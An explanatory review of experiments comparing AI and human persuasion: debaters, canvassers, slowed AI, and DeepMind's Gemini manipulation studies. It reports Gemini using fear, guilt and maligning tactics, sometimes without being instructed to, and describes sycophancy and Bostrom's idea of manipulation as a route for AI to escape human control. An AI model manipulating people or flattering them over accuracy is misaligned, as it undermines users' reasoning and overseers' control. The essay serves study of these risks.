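# Do better memory and prediction give AI systems more influence over people than humans have?

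## The claim, and how influence is measured

Social influence is a change in a person's beliefs, decisions or behaviour caused by another party's communication or presence. Parents, colleagues, advertisers and politicians all exert it, mostly by persuasion, which is influence through communication, whether by good reasons or bad. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce language, now exert it too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

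AI systems have advantages that seem likely to matter in a conversation. They are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, they answer within a second or so, and their developers can let them keep a record of every exchange. The strong form of the claim is that a system that forgets nothing and quickly predicts how people will react will gain more influence over them than another human could.

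### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and extreme version of the claim in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that surpass human intelligence. He listed social manipulation among the "superpowers" that he thought might help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use it to escape human control, gain support and encourage courses of action that suited its goals. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Experiments with chatbots and paid volunteers come nowhere near testing that, but they can show whether an AI system influences people more than a specified group of humans does.

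The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same summary, disputed that greater intelligence brings much greater power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a spectacular gain in power. A supercomputer may therefore be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not spectacularly more powerful. A participant in the group's discussion said that humans may owe their dominance more to better ways of storing, retrieving and passing on information than to general intelligence. That would favour a machine with superior recall. But whole societies achieved that dominance over many generations, so it is weak evidence about what happens when one party to a conversation remembers more than the other.

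Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so even at the lower figure an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second that passes. Getting the better of it in a high-stakes negotiation "would be near impossible", he wrote. He also expected AIs to read every book on a subject and retain it almost perfectly. The arithmetic is right (a million seconds is about eleven and a half days), but the comparison assumes "all else being equal", and a processor cycle is not the same amount of thinking as the firing of a neuron. Extra thinking time also helps only while there is something left to work out. In the board game Go, his other example, both players see the whole position, whereas a negotiator faces someone who has private information and can leave.

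Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, list more practical reasons why an AI could out-persuade a dedicated human. It can write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. It does not tire, has no reputation to protect, and has endless "social stamina", so it can keep talking to people whom others find draining. It is also cheap enough to check in with a patient as often as works best, whereas a doctor who wants the patient to exercise may see them only every few months. The AI can adjust its message based on its dealings with all its other patients. It can also play a role, such as that of a mental health professional, and people may then trust its answers more than they should.

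The list includes foresight, in the form of choosing among drafts, but not perfect memory. Burtell and Woodside mention memory only in passing, as something that the companion chatbot Replika lacked and that might make such products more appealing. Most of the remaining items are about providing more conversation for less money. Companies also have a financial reason to develop persuasive AI. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on an online forum, describes persuasion as a profitable and "easy-to-train-for" use of machine learning.

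Burtell and Woodside argued from general considerations, not measurements, and they also listed handicaps. An AI has no body language and no first-hand experience, such as having eaten at a restaurant it reviews. People often distrust new technology. And nobody knew whether people would conform to a machine in private as they conform to those around them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) have since run an experiment that bears on distrust, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In short chats about immigration policy, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI shifted opinion as much as one that claimed to be human. The estimated difference was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033.

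### The abilities behind the claim

"Memory and prediction" covers several abilities, and a system can be far ahead of people in one and behind them in another. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by scholars from more than a dozen institutions, lists as separate strengths prediction, computing power (speed and memory together), concentration, processing large amounts of data, and anticipating others' behaviour. It warns that such strengths can also create "opportunities for manipulation". Questions about influence require treating five abilities separately.

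Recall means retrieving what happened earlier with a particular person. A language model by itself retains nothing between conversations, so recall across conversations requires persistent memory, meaning stored records of earlier conversations that the system can use in later ones.

Knowledge is what the model learned in training, such as facts about housing policy. A chatbot can have a lot of this knowledge without having any information about the tenant it is talking to.

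In conversation, speed means throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. Higher throughput allows higher claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, accurate or not.

Prediction of behaviour is a forecast of what someone will do. Causal prediction is a forecast of how that person's response would change if one said or did something different, and it is the ability a persuader actually needs. Take an invented case of two possible donors. Anna will give with a probability of 95% whether or not a fundraiser calls. Ben will give with a probability of 30% if nobody calls and 50% if somebody does. A good predictor of behaviour ranks Anna first. But the gain from a call is the probability of a gift with the call minus the probability without it:

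- Anna: 0.95 − 0.95 = 0
- Ben: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

The fundraiser should ring Ben. A system could forecast everyone's donations very accurately without being able to tell the fundraiser whom to ring or what to say, because records of what people did rarely show what they would have done otherwise.

Two techniques try to turn such forecasts into better messages. Personalisation fits a message to what is known about its recipient. A reward model is a second model that engineers train to score candidate replies, in this case by their predicted persuasiveness. The system can then write many drafts and send the one with the highest score, like a software version of the speechwriting team Burtell and Woodside describe.

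A capability gap is the measured difference between an AI system and a stated group of humans on one ability, and it need not produce any difference in influence. Suppose an AI predicts people's reactions correctly 80% of the time and a salesman 60%. If both would open with the same sentence anyway, the AI's better prediction makes no difference. Extra knowledge also adds no influence if the listener won't stay to hear it. In a second experiment, with 5,267 participants and three political issues, Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot could draw on far more information and could answer objections, which no advertisement can, yet it was no more persuasive. The advertisements came out ahead by 0.059 points on the five-point scale. AI systems have since done better against human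 opponents, and in the 2026 contest of Hackenburg and colleagues they beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Still, the advertisement result is a reason not to infer influence from abilities alone.

### From ability to influence

Chen and colleagues borrow a scheme from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most laboratory studies skip the first step because they pay people to read or chat. A more detailed scheme has six steps, and an advantage can disappear at any of them.

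1. Reaching the person. Somebody has to open the message or join the conversation. Chen and colleagues paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the offer, fewer than one in a hundred held a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages.
2. Holding attention. People drift off, or reply with one word. Reach is the share of intended targets who enter the interaction and stay in it, so it takes in this step as well as the one before.
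3. Being trusted. The psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-authors, whose 1953 book Burtell and Woodside summarise, put the communicator's trustworthiness and perceived intentions among the main factors in persuasion. Memory could cut either way here. A chatbot that brings up a remark from last spring may seem attentive, or it may seem to be keeping a file.
4. Changing a belief. This is what most experiments measure.
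5. Changing an action. A new opinion often stays an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.
6. The change lasting. Durability is how much of an effect remains when researchers measure the same people again later.

Influence on a population depends on the product of these steps, so a large lead at one step can still result in little influence overall. Suppose two campaigns each target 10,000 people. The first reaches half of them and changes the minds of 2% of those it reaches, or 100 people. The second is five times as persuasive, at 10%, but reaches only 1% of its targets, so it changes the minds of 10 people. Real cases are more complicated. People who volunteer to talk to a chatbot may be easier to persuade than those who scroll past, and Chen and colleagues, comparing transcripts, found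 that their paid survey participants engaged more willingly than people who came through the advertisements. Some cases also skip some of the six steps, as when someone gives in to nagging and acts without changing any beliefs.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Definitions of persuasion differ. Burtell and Woodside count only changes in what an AI system's users believe to be true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, also includes getting people to do or say particular things. The wider definition is more useful here because beliefs and actions don't always change together. Burtell and Woodside also drop the usual condition that the persuader must intend the change, since a chatbot can persuade someone of something its designers never intended.

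Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This is an adequate working definition, but philosophers disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics that a hypothetical Irving might use on Tonya: he can nag her, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her see that he will sulk if she refuses (emotional blackmail). An earlier version of the entry acknowledges that perhaps not everyone would call all of these tactics manipulation. Noggle's *Manipulation in Politics* (2021) begins with a broad description of manipulation as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. Taken alone, that description would also fit an honest argument.

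*Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, describes four main rival accounts of manipulation. Three define it as hidden influence, as subverting someone's autonomy, or as bypassing their reason. The fourth and most influential treats it as trickery: the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper rejects the trickery account and says that counterexamples have badly weakened the other three. A counterexample to the bypassing account could be a candidate without religious convictions who fills his speeches with scripture so that devout voters will think he is one of them. Many people would say that he manipulates these voters, even though they reason from what they hear to the conclusion he wants, and his plan depends on their doing so.

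This dispute matters in practice when the persuader is a machine. Under the trickery account, researchers have to establish what a chatbot takes the norms of belief to be and whether it was trying to make someone break them. The bypassing definition has faults, but it suits experiments better because researchers can test whether the conversation left the listener less able to weigh reasons. Some cases remain borderline, such as sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering its user ahead of accuracy. Sycophancy may involve no plan or pressure and still leave the user more confident in a mistaken belief.

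### Percentage points

Most of the figures in this field are percentage-point effects: the average shift on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Suppose researchers ask people how far they agree with a policy, assign them at random to two groups, and ask again after a conversation. People in one group talk to an AI that argues for the policy, and their average goes from 40 to 52. The other group is an active control, a comparison group that has a conversation of the same kind with no persuasion in it, about gardening perhaps. Its average goes from 40 to 42. The effect is

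(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points.

Without the control group, the researchers would have reported 12 points. Two of those points come from things unrelated to the argument, such as answering the same question twice or being in a good mood after a pleasant chat. If human persuaders in the invented study had moved people by 6 points relative to the same control group, the AI's advantage would be 4 points. Random assignment matters as much as the control group because it makes the groups alike on average beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues use this design, with an attitude score averaged from three questions and a control group that chats with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. They estimate the difference with a statistical model that also adjusts for each person's starting score. Published estimates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that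 it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study.

An effect of 10 points on such a scale is an average change. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or a few people may have moved a lot and the rest not at all, so it does not mean that the AI won over a tenth of the audience. Other studies count supporters, so a percentage point is one person in a hundred. In the donation experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, so a point is an average of one extra penny per person.

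Cheaper measures are less trustworthy. One is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for rating the persuasion risk of its o1 model mainly on such judgments, and point out that perceived and actual effects rarely go together. Another is to have a second AI play the listener. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini played a voter. Nearly every model persuaded it more than half of the time, and some smaller models did as well as much larger ones. A model's size therefore may not determine how persuasive it is, but the test included no human listeners.

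Measuring how long an effect lasts requires a second survey, and the result can depend on what the researchers count. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot's effect on a five-point index of three questions fell from 0.363 points straight after the conversation to 0.206 five weeks later, so 57% of it remained. One of the three questions was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and Chen and colleagues also measured the share of people who supported this. The gain in support fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, less than two fifths of the original effect.

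## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Many early comparisons set chatbots against online volunteers who had little reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger first, and some later work cites it under his name.) Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each. For each question, a partner in a chat window argued for one of the answers, which was right about half the time. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

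Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 67.5% of questions and human persuaders on 59.9%. A control group that took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that group, accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher when Claude argued for the right answer and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. With human persuaders, the difference was 7.8 points in each direction.

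Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question while their success stayed level. Quiz takers seem to have followed Claude less because they remembered its earlier wrong arguments. Some stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, and after that they followed it on 60.5% of questions instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made no measurable difference. The choice of model also mattered. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 beat the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers.

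Liu and colleagues then looked for the reason in the chat logs. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans wrote 14, but message length did not clearly explain Claude's lead. Of the five language features they tested together, only the use of words of total certainty, such as "completely", clearly explained it. Confidence may persuade people, or these words may accompany something else that does. Finding out whether the amount of text matters required varying it deliberately.

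### The human opponents

Hackenburg and colleagues did so in the second of four experiments, which together involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, a listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age, then exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it. Software randomly paired each listener with an AI or a human who was online then, and nobody told the listener which. The two took strict turns, up to ten each, and the listener could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

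The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers instructed them to persuade mainly by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

The researchers chose the human persuaders much more carefully. The weakest group was a sample of ordinary online workers. To find better ones, the researchers held a three-week, four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions and eleven winners of continental titles. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

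| Human group | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in listeners' attitudes | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 paid hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

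On top of the hourly rate, the best four in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. The bonus came to about £159 for the average debater. The debaters also chose the issues, voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively.

The AI shifted attitudes by just under 13 points, and the debaters achieved about two thirds of that effect. Skill clearly helps, since the debaters did much better than random laypeople. But the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite their experience, which may be because their work doesn't involve typing arguments about pensions.

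The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect separately, because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals. None exceeded the AI's average, which was 13.9 points in this analysis. The best, a debater who had received extra coaching, reached 9.9. This does not rule out a rare person who is more persuasive than the AI, because many persuaders had only ten or twenty conversations and the statistical method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average. Chance alone would produce about 16 if every human were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

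The AI led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially agreed less with the proposal, at 8.7 points for the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move, so this need not mean that the AI is especially good at persuading opponents. Its lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

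In the first two experiments, more listeners dropped out of conversations with humans than with the AI, which may have biased the results. If the humans lost their most persuadable listeners, they would look less persuasive than they were. The researchers recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about the missing people, and the AI still did better.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

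In the second experiment, the researchers tried to narrow the gap by both helping the humans and limiting the AI. To help the humans, they invited back 43 of the debaters and gave them a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own transcripts, see how far each conversation had moved the listener, and ask what the AI would have written at any point. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool before trying again.

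After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from a statistical model that pools three experiments, so it is not the right starting point for this comparison.) The debaters' gain accounts for about half of that fall, and the rest seems to reflect a slightly weaker performance by the AI the second time.

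In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. To handicap the AI, the researchers then made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and aim for an average of 51 words.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day so that the average over the whole experiment would come out right:

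target for the day = (51 − p × m) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of planned conversations already completed, and m is the model's average message length so far. If a model has completed 40% of its conversations and averaged 60 words per message, its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. If it meets that target, its final average will be 51 words.

Slowing the AI eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI at full speed beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points. Because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to the two versions, this is good evidence that throughput produced the AI's advantage over the experts. We can't tell whether message length or the lack of a wait mattered more, since the researchers changed both together.

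Throughput explains less of the AI's lead over ordinary people than of its lead over debaters. When slowed to a human pace, the AI only matched the coached debaters, who shifted attitudes by 9.7 points. Random laypeople in the first experiment shifted them by 4.7 points. This comparison is approximate because it spans two experiments, but it suggests that an AI held to a human pace would still be about twice as persuasive as the average person.

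### Do more claims persuade people?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI had an advantage because its longer messages could hold more information. At full speed it made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Slowing it also lowered listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by almost 12 points. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Listeners found the slowed AI more human-like, but this evidently did not make up for its giving less information.

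Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89) across the groups of humans and versions of AI in the first two experiments. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in each conversation, the remaining difference in persuasive effect between humans and full-speed AI was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The 89% figure comes from only 13 averages, four of them from human groups. With so few points, any feature that rises from laypeople to debaters to AI would fit well. The experiment also didn't randomly assign the number of claims. Besides holding more claims, a longer message has more room to answer objections, give examples and restate a point, and its length may make the writer seem expert. The experiment shows that throughput matters, but it is a plausible guess that the claims themselves contribute.

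The debaters' figures suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. An increase of 54%, or 1.6 claims, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, yet the slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were also 1.4 points more persuasive than their claim counts would predict, although that difference just missed statistical significance. Perhaps the debaters chose better points or connected them better with what the listener had said.

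Accuracy seems to have had little effect on persuasiveness. Some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate, but the number of claims alone, true or false, accounted for 90% of the variation in persuasiveness among the AI versions. That leaves little for accuracy to explain. Information-rich AI might still leave voters better informed, but a company would not have to make its model truthful to make it persuasive.

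The pace of the claims also makes it harder to say what kind of influence this is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends writing. Nobody can check claims at that rate, so the listener can still weigh the arguments but has to take most of the facts on trust.

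### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers tried to raise money by text for Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to focus on what a donation achieves in practice.

The AI raised more than the canvassers, by 14.7 percentage points of the listener's £1 bonus in the revised version of the paper and 10.8 points in the first. In the first version, donations were 17.2 points above the control group after a conversation with the AI and 6.4 points above it after one with a canvasser. The share of listeners who gave something was also 6.0 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated more.

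The AI's lead therefore extended from attitudes to actions, but the stakes were tiny. The money was a bonus that people had just received, and their willingness to give some of it away is weak evidence that they would set up a monthly payment from their own bank account.

The cause is also less clear than in the policy experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not slow the AI down this time. They asked listeners to rate their partner on seven things that might encourage giving, such as stirring their emotions or helping them make a concrete plan to donate. The AI scored higher on all seven, although it had instructions to pursue only one. It may have used all seven, but people who are impressed by someone tend to give high marks on every question, so the ratings can't show which of the seven increased donations.

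### What remained after five to ten months

The researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept about 15% of its effect and the humans about 5%, but the gap between them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

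In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, 57% of the effect remained after five weeks. If it kept fading at that rate, about 9% would remain after five months and less than 1% after ten. The 15% in the British data is therefore slightly more than steady decay would predict. This is only a rough check because the topics and models differed, but both studies found that most of the change disappears within months if nobody renews it.

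How much it matters if the effect fades depends on what the persuader wants. A charity keeps the money it received on the day, and a campaign that reaches voters shortly before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote. Someone who wants to change a person's politics permanently gains very little. These experiments did not test what happens when a persuader argues the same issue with the same person again.

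### When listeners judge a debate

Formal debating produced a less one-sided result. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, competed in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. The debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each had six turns. Five independent raters per debate saw an anonymised version, picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

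The model won 51.2% of the time and came sixth among the 21 competitors on average score. The 51.2% is presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, since 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. Even if every verdict were independent, the margin of error would be about four points either way, so the model was roughly level with its opponents. It generally scored higher on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and about the same on convincingness, evidence and originality.

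The results may differ from those of the policy conversations partly because those conversations used Llama 3.1, which is older than most of the systems that beat the champions. The tasks also differ. A judge can decide that one side argued better and still believe the other. Judges also hear an opponent answer each argument, whereas listeners in the policy conversations had only their own objections to weigh against the AI's arguments.

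To illustrate the second difference, suppose that an AI moves a listener 13 points towards a proposal and a debater would move the same listener 8 points away from it. If the two effects simply add up, a listener who hears both moves 5 points towards the proposal, so a side that seems very persuasive on its own can have only a modest advantage once somebody argues back.

An audience can also feel that it learned more from one debater yet move toward the other's position. In 2019 IBM's Project Debater, a system built for formal argument, debated preschool subsidies live against the former European champion Harish Natarajan. In the audience, 58% thought the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge, and 20% thought Natarajan had. Yet support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62% and support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%, so he won despite using fewer facts. Project Debater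 was much weaker than later systems, and it was speaking aloud to a crowd, but the result suggests that persuasion depends on more than information.

In the 2026 debates, the two measures tended to agree. Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own views usually shifted towards the side they chose as the winner, whether that was the model or the human. It is unclear whether a good performance changed their minds or whether they gave the win to the side they had come to agree with.

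### Is it fair to slow the AI down?

Slowing the AI is the only fair way to find out which ability produces its lead, since otherwise the contest is partly one of typing speed. Matching the pace showed that the AI did not win by understanding the listener better than a champion debater does, or at least that any such advantage was too small to detect. The task also gave it little opportunity to use recall of the individual, because it was talking to strangers. The researchers asked it for information, not for a forecast of how each listener would react. Selecting replies or tailoring them to the person might make the AI more persuasive, but it won without doing either.

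The full-speed comparison is better for judging who has more influence, because speed is part of an AI system's ability and no company will make its chatbot wait a minute and a half to match human competitors. A human campaign can hire more canvassers, but none of them can write 300 relevant words in a second.

A stronger reason to doubt the full-speed result is that text favors the AI. The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a debater could say well over 200 words in those 95 seconds, while a talking AI has to go slowly enough for the listener to follow. If the AI's lead over experts comes from producing more words in the same time, voice conversation should remove a good part of it.

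Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text and that humans might do better or worse by voice or face to face. They cite other research that found only a small advantage for political video over text, and no gain in persuasion when people on video calls listened with particular care. Those studies address whether seeing and hearing a person makes them more persuasive, but not how moving from text to speech would change the relative speed of humans and AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' own results suggest that the change in speed would matter more.

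Champion debaters may also not be the most persuasive people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy as examples of peak human ability. Unlike someone typing to an anonymous volunteer for a quarter of an hour, they could draw on their reputations and their relationships with the people in front of them, and could offer things in return.

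The listeners were also unusual because they were earning about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to read 300-word messages that many people would skip. The researchers concede that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid study.

They also point out that the effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces. An AI that moves a listener by 13 points adds all 13 if the listener would otherwise have talked to nobody, but only 6 if it replaces a canvasser who would have moved them 7 points in the same direction. If it replaces a canvasser who would have moved them 7 points in the opposite direction, the difference is 20.

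## Manipulation tested on policy, money and health decisions

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to rely mainly on information, whereas in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues told a model to manipulate people. Most of the latter team works at Google DeepMind, and the model was the company's own Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. Their nine studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements, and had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, recruited through online work platforms.

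The researchers argue that an attempt to manipulate someone wrongs them even if it fails, because manipulation bypasses their capacity to reason, and that a successful attempt may also lead to a bad decision. They therefore measured propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, separately from efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it.

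### Three groups and three kinds of decision

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the manipulation group, participants chatted with a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics. In the goal-only group, Gemini also had a hidden goal, but it was not told to manipulate and was forbidden to invent facts or deceive anyone. The card group had no chatbot and instead turned over six cards with short arguments, all favouring the same side.

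The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making someone doubt the information around them, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency.

Participants marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after either the cards or the chat, which lasted at least five exchanges. They then faced two more choices, one that cost nothing and one that involved their own pay.

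In the policy studies, people considered a proposal such as a national minimum wage in India or police use of live facial recognition in the US. They could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a non-profit that shared their view. In the investment studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could ask to see a financial adviser about their own money. They could also stake an extra bonus ($1 in the US, £1 in the UK) on the division they had chosen, and the stake might double, stay the same or halve.

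In the health studies, people chose between two supplements. One sleeping tablet, for example, worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers explained afterwards that the non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist. But participants believed they were spending their own bonus, so their choices had a small financial cost.

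### What Gemini changed

Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people's beliefs were strengthened or flipped, not how many points they moved on the scale. For people who started in the middle or on the side that Gemini or the cards favoured, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end, for example from 60 to 80. For people who started on the other side, crossing the midpoint counted as a flip. This measure is crude because it counts a move from 49 to 51 as a flip but not a move from 5 to 45.

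The published counts give these percentages:

| Outcome | Manipulation group | Goal-only group | Card group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Investment: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
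| Investment: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Investment: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The researchers themselves report odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the investment studies, 316 people in the manipulation group strengthened their belief and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the card group. The odds ratio is

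(316 / 328) ÷ (99 / 489) = 0.963 ÷ 0.202 = 4.76.

The share of people who strengthened their belief was about three times as high (49% versus 17%), rather than nearly five times as high.

Gemini had its largest effects on investment decisions, where both chatbot groups did significantly better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, flipping them and getting people to stake their bonus. On policy, it changed beliefs and got more signatures, but the difference in donations could have been due to chance. On health, the manipulation group did better than the cards only at flipping beliefs, with an odds ratio of 1.42, and the goal-only group did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

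This ranking depends partly on how persuasive the cards were. In the manipulation group, Gemini strengthened beliefs most often on health (59%) and least often on investment (49%), the reverse of the ranking by odds ratio. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people in the health studies but only 17% in the investment studies. The health cards looked like reviews from other users, which Akbulut and colleagues think people may have found more appealing than analysts' opinions. But weak cards do not explain the whole investment result, because Gemini also flipped more beliefs on investment than on the other subjects.

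The effects on behaviour are harder to interpret. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the researchers counted only signatures on the side that Gemini or the cards had favoured. Some of the extra signatures therefore follow automatically from the changed opinions. In the investment studies, people staked their bonus on the division they had chosen, even if Gemini had argued against it, so the chat may have made them more confident without making them more likely to follow Gemini's advice. The bet was also fairly favourable, since they could gain a pound or lose 50p.

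Gemini had no significant effect on the two choices that simply cost people money, donating and paying for a trial. In the fundraising experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI raised donations considerably, but it was asking for the donation itself, whereas Gemini argued about a policy and the request for money came afterwards. An AI may need to target an action directly to have much effect on it.

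Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the British differed from the Americans in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indians were more willing to sign, seek advice or spend money, but fewer strengthened their beliefs. Americans were more likely than the British to strengthen their beliefs about policy and to donate. But these comparisons combine all three experimental groups, including people who saw only cards, so they do not show whether Gemini's advantage over the cards was larger in one country than another. Each country also had its own policy proposals. Akbulut and colleagues are right to warn against applying results from one country to another, but the differences could come from the participants, the topics or the model.

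### How often Gemini manipulated

To measure propensity, or how often Gemini used the eight tactics, the researchers had another language model check its replies in the policy studies. The checker found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies in the manipulation group and 8.8% in the goal-only group, so Gemini sometimes used them without being told to. The most common were appeals to fear, maligning other groups and appeals to guilt.

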